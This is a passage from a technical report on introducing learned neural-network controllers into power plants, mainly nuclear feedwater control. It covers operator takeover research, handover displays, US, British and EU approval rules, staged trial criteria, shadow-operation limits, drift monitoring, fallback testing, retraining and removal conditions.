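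In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested takeovers on a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed results from 87. One group had basic alarms and paper procedures. A second also had a system that filtered out less important alarms, and a third added on-screen procedures. The fourth added AI software that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed a few steps to take.

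Each participant faced three failures:

- The automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed, and the backup started slowly.
- A cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor during a flood of alarms. The participant had to hold the temperature down for 18 minutes.

In the first two scenarios, the group with AI support switched to manual control sooner and recovered the plant faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone. In the third, the AI brought no clear improvement, and its users merely acknowledged more alarms. Filtering the alarms did help in that scenario, where the second group made fewer errors than the first. The AI support therefore worked best on the simpler failures, where operators need it least. Amazu and colleagues compared many measures, so some of the smaller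 differences may be due to chance, and experienced operators might behave differently.

Diagnosis can be hard even in a simple process. O'Hara and colleagues describe an experiment in which four groups of 11 students ran a simulated pasteuriser and had to tell failed sensors from failed equipment. Three groups were right less than half the time. The fourth group did better. It had a graphical display and a real sensor for every quantity, so its members could check one reading against another.

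Researchers disagree about whether more automation makes takeovers worse. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had people direct simulated air traffic with software that helped detect conflicts between aircraft. When the software failed to resolve a conflict, people with less automation dealt with it faster than those with more. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the same pattern among expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Critics replied that the nuclear study relied partly on the operators' own ratings and might have lacked the statistical power to detect an effect.

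The nuclear study used suitable participants and a suitable kind of plant, but its failure to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists. An owner should therefore time the plant's own crews on its own simulator and include failures in which no equipment has broken. Skraaning (2024) calls many of these failures "systemic" in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*. For example, automation can hide a fault elsewhere in the plant, work against another automatic system, or keep running outside the conditions it was designed for. Norway's Institute for Energy Technology is studying such failures with individual operators on a simulated small reactor.

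### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Operators have other work to do, and a controller that almost never fails gives them little reason to watch it. O'Hara and colleagues call the result over-reliance, in which people keep trusting automation after it has stopped working. When the controller finally disconnects, operators have to work out the state of the plant while controlling it.

Reliable automation also gives operators less practice at taking control. By Brookhaven's estimate, a plant with two feedwater systems loses automatic control about once in six years. If five crews share the shifts equally, each crew would face a real takeover about once in 30 years, and many operators would retire without having had one.

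An NRC study found that computer-based emergency procedures turned a job for three people into a job mainly for one. When the software failed during simulator training, the crews went back to paper and to three people without much difficulty. But they were new to the software, so they were returning to their usual way of working. A crew that had trained only with the software would have had to learn to work from paper as a team of three during the emergency.

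Adelard expects operators of AI systems to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. Simulator sessions can maintain that skill, provided they include failures of the learned controller. Short periods of manual control on the real plant are more realistic, but each one carries some risk of a trip, so they suit a slow process better than a feedwater loop at full power.

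### Inheriting an unusual state

An operator may take over a plant that is already in an abnormal condition. Suppose a feed pump is slowly losing capacity, and the controller has compensated by gradually opening the feedwater valve from its usual position of about 50% to 90%. This keeps the level at 44%, so the level display looks normal throughout. When the controller disconnects, the operator has only 10 percentage points of valve travel left instead of about 50, and each point adds less flow than usual.

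A PID controller can hide a failing pump in the same way. A learned controller may also move valves in ways that no operator would think of, as the one at ENEOS did. If it disconnects partway through such a manoeuvre, the operator may not know whether to finish the manoeuvre or undo it.

Limits on the operating envelope can prevent some of this. For example, the plant could raise an alarm when the valve stays above 70% open for an hour, even if the level is normal. It could also record the last settings at which the conventional controller ran steadily, so that the operator has a familiar state to return to.

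### What the operator needs to see

A message such as "controller fault" leaves the operator to reconstruct everything else. A single handover display could show:

| Information | Example for feedwater | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Why the controller disconnected | Forecast level too low; all level sensors agree | Looking for a sensor fault that does not exist |
| Which outputs the plant is holding | Valve held at 55%; pump speed still automatic | Waiting for the valve to correct itself |
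| Which limits are near | Level 36%, falling 3 points a minute; alarm in 40 s, trip in 3 min 40 s | Spending too long on diagnosis |
| What mode each loop is in | Valve: manual, from the standby controller; pump: automatic | Using a control that no longer works |

The operator needs to know the reason for the disconnection to judge which readings to trust. If a level sensor caused it, the display should mark that sensor's reading as suspect. O'Hara and colleagues also want displays to distinguish measured values from calculated ones, since one bad sensor can distort every value calculated from it. They recommend showing the recovery steps as well, much as the AI support did in the formaldehyde experiment.

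Delayed displays are dangerous when operators take control. O'Hara and colleagues describe a chemical plant where an overloaded control computer stopped updating its screens. While waiting for a response, the operators kept moving valves until some were fully open or fully closed, and the plant had an emergency shutdown. A visible clock on each reading would have shown that the data were old.

The display must also show when the takeover is complete. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa et al., 2025) cites a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One in which the transfer of control rods from automatic to manual was incomplete and reactor power rose too high within about 40 seconds. The paper's list of unsafe handovers includes those in which the operator takes over before understanding the state of the plant, or the machine stops checking for faults before the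 operator has control. The monitors should therefore keep running after the learned controller disconnects.

### How much to rely on operators

One view is that human supervision should be the main safeguard. Adelard considers the most realistic approach for nuclear plants to be one where a person mediates all or the key decisions of an AI system. Operators know things that no monitor measures, such as which instrument a technician is working on, and they can recognise that something is odd without a rule for it. At Uljin 3 in South Korea, a software error corrupted data in the plant control system, and pumps started and valves moved without a command. The operators noticed and dealt with it without harm.

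The opposing view is that an owner cannot count on operators in the safety analysis when a failure is fast or looks like normal operation. Adelard itself warns that human mediation may not suit systems designed for rapid decisions. Mascherona and colleagues treat the handover as a hazard in its own right, and argue that high automation is acceptable only if its risk is acceptable.

A simple calculation shows where each view applies. Take a learned controller that gives two trip-causing commands a year, one slow and visible, the other fast or normal-looking. If operators catch 90% of the first kind and none of the second, the plant trips

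0.1 + 1 = 1.1 times a year

Suppose an AI controller has two equally common kinds of failure. Operators catch 90% of the first kind, which are slow and visible, and none of the second. For every two failures, one of each kind, they miss an average of 1.1. Training that raises the catch rate for slow failures from 90% to 99% reduces this only to 1.01. An output limit that turns half of the second kind into slow, visible failures reduces it to 0.65, with no improvement in the operators. Better supervision helps most when failures are already slow enough for operators to see.

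| Function of the learned controller | Time available | Suitable role for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Advising on boiler efficiency | Hours | Main safeguard |
| Choosing setpoints within safe limits for a PID loop | Minutes to hours | Main safeguard, with the engineers' setpoints to return to |
| Controlling a slow process that has no automatic backup | Depends on the process | Only fallback, so someone trained must always be free |
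| Correcting the feedwater valve by up to 5 points | About 3 minutes from the alarm | Second fallback, behind the PID controller |
| Driving the feedwater valve without limits | Seconds | None that the owner can credit |

Tripping the plant by hand is a partial exception because it needs much less diagnosis than taking over a loop. Owners can write simple instructions for learned controllers, like the one the operators followed at Browns Ferry 3. For example, operators would trip the reactor if the level fell below a stated value after a disconnection.

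If one team supervised several small reactors, as some plans propose, operators could take longer to notice a fault, the first step of a takeover, because they would be dividing their attention among the reactors. Developers often argue that safer designs and more automation will allow smaller crews. Sweden's nuclear regulator, SSM, notes in *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) that no reliable operating data yet support that assumption.

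## Approval, trial operation and later changes

Before installing a learned controller in a working plant, the owner has to find out who must approve it. In the United States, the owner of a nuclear plant can often make a change without the NRC's prior approval. Whether this is true for a learned feedwater controller depends largely on how much equipment it controls.

### Changes without prior approval in the United States

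The test for approval is section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR, the government's online edition, text as of 9 July 2026). It covers any equipment in the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses possible accidents, whether or not the equipment is safety-related. These reports normally describe feedwater control. Replacing a PID controller with a neural network counts as a change because it alters the method of controlling a function.

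The owner needs a licence amendment if the change requires new technical specifications, which are the operating limits in the licence, or if it meets any one of eight criteria. Four of them matter most for feedwater control:

- a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already evaluates
- a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
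- the possibility of a different type of accident
- the possibility that equipment important to safety will malfunction with a different result

The other four concern the consequences of accidents and malfunctions, the limits on barriers that contain radioactivity, and the methods used in the safety analysis.

Loss of feedwater is one of the accidents that safety reports evaluate, so the first criterion applies. The regulation gives no figure for "minimal". If control failures now cause a loss of feedwater once in ten years, and the owner treats an increase of up to 10% as minimal, the learned controller can add no more than one loss in 100 years. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 years without a failure. The owner is better off relying on the design, for example by showing that a 5-point limit on the network's correction leaves the PID controller able to hold the level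 whatever the network does.

The criterion on malfunctions depends on the result, not the cause. A valve that closes because a network estimated swell wrongly has the same effect on the plant as one that closes because a circuit failed. The older test was stricter. It covered any possible malfunction "of a different type" (Federal Register, 1999), so an owner would have found it harder to argue that a network's error was not a new type of malfunction.

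The result does change if one controller can move more equipment than the safety report assumed. Suppose the report analyses one feedwater valve opening too far and sending 20 points too much flow to one steam generator. A network that commands the valves of both steam generators could open both and cool the reactor about twice as fast. A separate 5-point limit on each valve solves this by holding the total excess to 10 points, half of what the report already covers. Giving each steam generator its own copy of the network does not, because identical networks with similar readings will make the same mistake at the same time. A cautious owner would apply this criterion even if it is debatable whether feedwater control is "important to safety", because its failures put demands on equipment that certainly is.

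The regulation defines procedures to include the operator actions and response times that the safety report assumes, so relying on an operator as the fallback may itself be a change. Temporary installations are not exempt from the evaluation. A trial can also count as a "test or experiment" under the regulation if it runs equipment outside the bounds in the safety report or in a way inconsistent with the report's analyses.

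If no criterion applies, the owner writes an evaluation explaining why and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC may therefore first hear of a learned controller up to two years after it begins operating.

### The proposed risk-based alternative

In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC would let owners use a plant's risk model to answer the first two criteria. The main measures are core damage frequency, meaning how many times a year analysts expect the core to be damaged, and the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity. For extra losses of feedwater, the calculation is

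increase in core damage frequency = extra losses a year × chance that one loss damages the core

Suppose the new controller adds one loss in ten years and one loss in 100,000 damages the core, an illustrative figure. The increase is

0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001 a year

or one in a million years. The controller has doubled the number of feedwater losses in the earlier example, yet it has barely changed the calculated risk. The proposed test could therefore be much easier to pass than one based on the frequency of the losses themselves.

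It would still be difficult to use for a neural network. The risk model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC would need to have accepted the model in an earlier application. There is no accepted failure rate for a learned controller, so the owner would have to assume a pessimistic one. The owner would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). The other six criteria would remain, including the one on malfunctions with a different result, so a network that commands several valves would face the same obstacle as now.

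The public could comment on the package until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that NRC chairman Ho Nieh was aiming for the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The package was still pending in October, when the NRC finalized a different rule, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the president's executive order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. eCFR's *Updating licensing-basis information and determining the need for NRC approval* sets out a separate process for plants licensed under Part 53.

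Coal and gas plants have no equivalent of section 50.59, and approval is mostly up to the owner, the insurer and the equipment supplier. Federal workplace safety rules require US chemical plants that handle large amounts of hazardous substances to have a written procedure for managing changes.

### What the British regulator expects

In Britain, the ONR describes its approach as goal-setting and technology-neutral, so a plant can use AI if it gives an adequate justification. The formal control is Licence Condition 22 rather than a list of eight criteria. According to the ONR inspection guide, this condition requires the plant to have adequate arrangements for any modification or experiment that may affect safety.

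The operator grades each modification by its importance to safety and, where appropriate, divides it into stages. The ONR can then impose a hold point, which the operator may not pass without the ONR's written consent. This staged process suits a learned controller because the ONR can agree to shadow operation without agreeing to later stages.

British regulators have little experience with AI. In an earlier trial project, they found "limited established relevant good practice" to use as a benchmark, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. The latest project, which ONR (2026) completed after seven months, dealt with computer vision and data classification. An international exercise, described in ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, considered AI that detects anomalies in live plant data, but none of these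 projects covered a neural network that controls a valve.

Adelard judges that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing such systems. It considers the British nuclear industry to be early in the first of three phases and expects the first low-integrity uses in the second, which it puts at one to five years. The first applicant with a learned feedwater controller will therefore probably have to develop much of the argument itself.

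### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property.

This definition is broader than the American definition of safety-related because it refers to property. Too much feedwater can carry water into the steam lines and damage the turbine, so on a literal reading, a learned feedwater controller could be a safety component even if nobody relies on it in an accident.

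The Act's introductory text supports the opposite conclusion. It describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems for monitoring water pressure and for controlling fire alarms in data centres. A feedwater controller does not fit this description, because the plant cannot run without feedwater control. Introductory text helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its definitions, so the question remains open. The better reading is that an ordinary feedwater controller is not a safety component, provided independent trips protect the equipment from the controller's errors. The argument is weaker for a plant in which nothing else would prevent the damage.

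A learned monitor is more likely to qualify than a learned controller. A neural network that disconnects a faulty controller before the controller damages the turbine directly protects the plant, and the plant could generate electricity without the network. An owner who uses conventional monitors avoids this problem.

The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as pressure equipment.

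### Technical guidance

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. Among other arrangements, it covers conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, as in a feedwater network with a separate low-level trip. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards and the second with additional methods, while no known methods are sufficient for the third. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, adds requirements and worked examples.

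IEC TR 63468 (2023) surveys uses of AI in instrumentation, control and electrical systems, but only at nuclear facilities. It is useful for finding out what others have tried, but it does not set acceptance criteria for a controller.

The most direct guidance for non-safety control comes from security agencies. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to check that AI is the right tool for the job, test it before use, keep people responsible for decisions, and make sure the process can continue safely when the AI fails.

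| Document | Binding? | Does it address non-safety control? |
|---|---|---|
| § 50.59 | Yes, on US nuclear plants | Yes, if the safety report describes the equipment |
| Licence Condition 22 | Yes, on British nuclear sites | Yes, if the change may affect safety |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Only if the controller is a safety component |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Partly, through the conventional protection around it |
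| IEC TR 63468 | No | Yes, as a survey |
| CISA and partners | No | Yes |

A contract or a regulator can make a voluntary document binding on a particular project. But none of these documents includes a numerical reliability requirement for learned controllers, so the owner has to set the criteria for each stage of the trial.

### Four stages of release

The table gives possible criteria for a learned feedwater controller that adds a correction to a PID controller's command. The figures are illustrative, and an owner should set the actual figures before the trial begins, while nobody has a stake in the results.

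| Stage | Entry criteria | Exit criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator tests | Engineers have finished the failure assessment, and the simulator includes the limits, monitors and fallback | 3,000 ordinary 48-hour runs, plus 1,000 runs of each important upset, without a trip; similar results on a second simulator |
| Shadow operation | The data link is one-way, and nobody can change the software without approval | Six months that include a startup, a shutdown and ten large power changes; at most three false alarms; an explanation for every large disagreement with the PID controller |
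| Narrow authority | Operators have practised disconnecting the controller; corrections stay within 5 points, at steady power above 15% | Six months with no unexplained disconnection; 20 planned disconnections in which the level stays within 2 points of its setpoint |
| Wider authority | Engineers have repeated the failure assessment with the wider limits, and the approval covers them | One full fuel cycle with no trip caused by the controller and better performance than the PID controller |

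A controller that misses an exit criterion should return to the previous stage, because extending the trial until the figures look better would defeat the purpose of setting the criterion.

In a slow process, operators can also carry out the controller's recommendations by hand before it gets direct control, as they did at ENEOS. This is a good way to find strange commands, but feedwater changes too quickly for operators to do this.

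A plant's first learned controller should also run a system less demanding than feedwater. Adelard recommends that the industry start with simpler, less critical systems so that later projects can use the experience. A cooling system that takes an hour to drift out of limits would let staff practise monitoring and disconnecting the controller at little risk.

### What shadow operation cannot show

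Shadow operation tests the controller's connections to the real plant. It reveals missing signals, late calculations, noisy sensors and operating conditions that were absent from the training data. Engineers can also count how often each monitor would have disconnected the controller.

A trial in which the plant never receives the network's commands can't show how the plant would respond to them. The existing controller keeps correcting the level, so the trial tests the network only under well-controlled conditions.

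Shadow operation can hide an unstable loop. Suppose a learned controller changes the feedwater flow by 40 points for every 1-point error in level, and equipment delays total 5 seconds. During shadow operation, the PID controller holds the level within 0.1 points of its setpoint. The learned controller's commands therefore stay within 4 points of the steam flow, and the records look normal.

If the network takes control, the level error e in the simple feedwater model follows

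de/dt = −0.01 × 40 × e(t − 5)

where e(t − 5) is the error five seconds earlier. A loop of this form is stable only if its overall gain multiplied by its delay is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Here the product is

0.4 × 5 = 2

so the level oscillates, and the swings double in size about every 20 seconds until the valve reaches its limits. An engineer could calculate the ratio of 40 from the records of such a simple controller. A neural network may have a different ratio in every operating condition.

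Shadow operation records can also make a controller with an integral term look worse than it would perform in real operation, because the integral term can wind up during shadow operation.

Engineers can partly close the gap by starting a simulator from each set of conditions recorded during the trial and letting the network control the next few minutes. The result is only as reliable as the simulator, but this is still a better test than comparing commands, because the network's errors change the conditions it has to control next.

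Shadow operation also misses rare events. If a plant loses a feed pump once in two years, the chance of seeing it happen in six months is

1 − e^(−0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 22%

The exit criteria for trial operation need to include particular events as well as a length of time. Simulation has to cover events that are too rare or too harmful to wait for.

### From narrow to wider authority

The narrow-authority stage is the first test of the complete loop. With the feedwater flow held within 5 points of the steam flow, the unstable controller in the example could move the level by no more than a quarter of a point either way. The monitors would count the valve reversals and the plant would disconnect the network, so the trial would reveal a serious fault without setting off an alarm.

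A controller that issues no bad commands in six months could still, at 95% confidence, average as many as six a year, so the owner has to justify giving it more authority by analyzing what would happen if it failed at the new limits. The owner can either write the section 50.59 evaluation for the widest authority planned and start with less, or repeat the evaluation before each increase.

Planned disconnections are the most valuable part of this stage because they show whether the transfer is smooth and whether the PID controller still works. Staff should disconnect the network first at steady power and then during small power changes, when the two controllers are most likely to differ.

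To find out whether the network is actually better, the plant can alternate between the two controllers, choosing the one for each week at random. Random choice prevents a mild spell of weather or a newly repaired valve from favouring one of them. If the average level error varies from week to week with a standard deviation σ, the number of weeks needed on each controller to detect a difference d is about

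n = 16 × σ² / d²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If σ and d are both 0.2 points, that means 16 weeks on each controller. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take 64 weeks on each, and an improvement that small may not be worth pursuing.

### Tracking drift

Once the controller is in permanent service, the plant will slowly change. The first signs may be that the valve moves more, the average level error grows, the controller reaches its output limits more often, or its command differs increasingly from the PID controller's.

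A fixed alarm limit is slow to detect small, lasting changes. A cumulative sum adds up the evidence from week to week:

S = the larger of 0 and (previous S + z − 0.5)

Here z is how far the week's valve movement is above normal, in standard deviations, and the plant investigates when S exceeds 4. If movement rises permanently by one standard deviation, this method detects it in about eight weeks on average, compared with about 44 weeks for an alarm set at three standard deviations. It gives a false alarm about once every six years, provided the weekly figures are independent.

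Engineers should look for a worn valve or a drifting sensor before retraining the network. Retraining on data from a faulty sensor teaches the network to treat the fault as normal, which leaves the fault in place and makes it harder to detect.

### Recording disconnections

A plant needs to count its own controller's disconnections and the hours the controller was in charge, because a count without the hours gives no failure rate. Each record should include:

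- the software version, the reactor power and the readings from the previous ten minutes
- the monitor or person that disconnected the controller, and the reason
- the fallback that took over and how far the level moved
- the cause, once engineers have found it, and whether the plant would have tripped without the disconnection

Disconnections by operators matter as much as automatic ones. If an operator switches the network off because the valve is "hunting", the monitors may have missed a real oscillation, or the operator may have misunderstood a normal manoeuvre. The second case would be a reason to improve the display or the training.

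A drop from four disconnections one year to two the next would not prove that the controller had improved, because four in a year is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about one to ten a year.

### Testing the fallback

If hidden failures of the fallback happen λ times a year and staff test it every T years, the average chance that it is broken when needed is about λT/2. With one hidden failure every ten years and yearly tests, that chance is about 5%.

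More frequent testing reduces it, but each test carries a small risk of tripping the plant. Suppose the learned controller gives two bad commands a year that would cause a trip without the fallback, and one test in 1,000 causes a trip:

| Time between tests | Trips a year from a broken fallback | Trips a year from testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| One month | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
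| One week | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.054 |

The best interval between tests is the one that makes the two risks equal, here about five weeks. The weeks of PID control in the comparison trial can serve as tests if the plant also tests the automatic switch that a monitor would trigger. In Britain, such tests may come under a separate licence condition, number 28 in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), which covers examination, inspection, maintenance and testing.

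### Retraining as a plant modification

The owner should treat every retrained network as a new controller and a modification of the plant, because retraining can change any of the controller's responses. The British *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* supports this view, since it defines a modification as any alteration to plants, operations, processes or safety cases.

The new version has to go through the same four stages, though some can be shorter. Engineers should repeat all the old simulator tests and compare the two versions separately in each operating condition. They can run the new version in shadow mode while the old one controls the plant, and they should keep the old version ready to reinstall.

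Approving a retrained network may take less work if the original case relied on limits outside the network. For example, if the section 50.59 evaluation assumed that the network could give any correction within 5 points, retraining does not affect that argument, and the owner mainly has to confirm that the limits, connections and fallback have not changed. If the evaluation relied on the network's test results, the owner has to start again after each retraining, so a network that keeps learning in service cannot be approved this way.

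Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A plant owner who makes such a modification can take on the legal duties of the original supplier.

A learned controller may need a new assessment even when nobody has retrained it. A faster valve, a replacement pump or an increase in the plant's rated power can make its training unsuitable. The plant's procedure for approving equipment changes should therefore include a check of any learned controller that uses or affects the equipment.

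### Network access and remote updates

A supplier may want a permanent connection so that it can monitor the controller's performance and send improvements. The Hatch 2 shutdown, which began with an update to an office computer, shows why a plant should be wary of such a connection. CISA and its partners prefer that the plant send selected data out without giving the AI or its supplier continuous access to the control network.

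The network that controls feedwater should run on a computer inside the plant, so that a broken outside connection cannot interrupt or delay its commands. The supplier can receive data through a one-way link. Plant staff should receive updates as files, test them on a separate computer and install them by hand, preferably during an outage.

Staff also need to know that the installed network is the one they approved. They can calculate a cryptographic hash of the approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the network. The control computer can repeat the calculation every time it starts and keep using the PID controller if the codes do not match. The output limits and monitor thresholds need the same protection, since widening the limits could allow outputs that staff had not approved, even from an unchanged network.

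### When to remove the controller

Owners find it easier to remove a controller if they agreed on the conditions beforehand. For the feedwater example, the plant might take the network out of service permanently if:

- it causes a trip, and engineers cannot find the cause or prevent a repeat
- monitors or operators disconnect it more than a set number of times in a year
- its advantage over a well-tuned PID controller is no longer worth the cost of monitoring, testing and retraining
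- the supplier stops supporting it, and nobody at the plant can retrain or test it
- the plant changes so much that the original assessment no longer applies

The third condition is the easiest to neglect, because a controller can perform steadily for years while its benefit disappears. If the network saved 0.1% of output compared with a badly tuned PID controller, retuning the PID controller might achieve most of the same saving.

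Under section 50.59, removing something from the plant counts as a change, so the owner has to evaluate removing the network too. By then, the plant's power may be changing faster than the PID controller can handle, or operators may be out of practice with it. Staff should run the plant on the PID controller for several weeks with the network disconnected but still installed, and retune the controller where necessary, before removing the computer and its data links.
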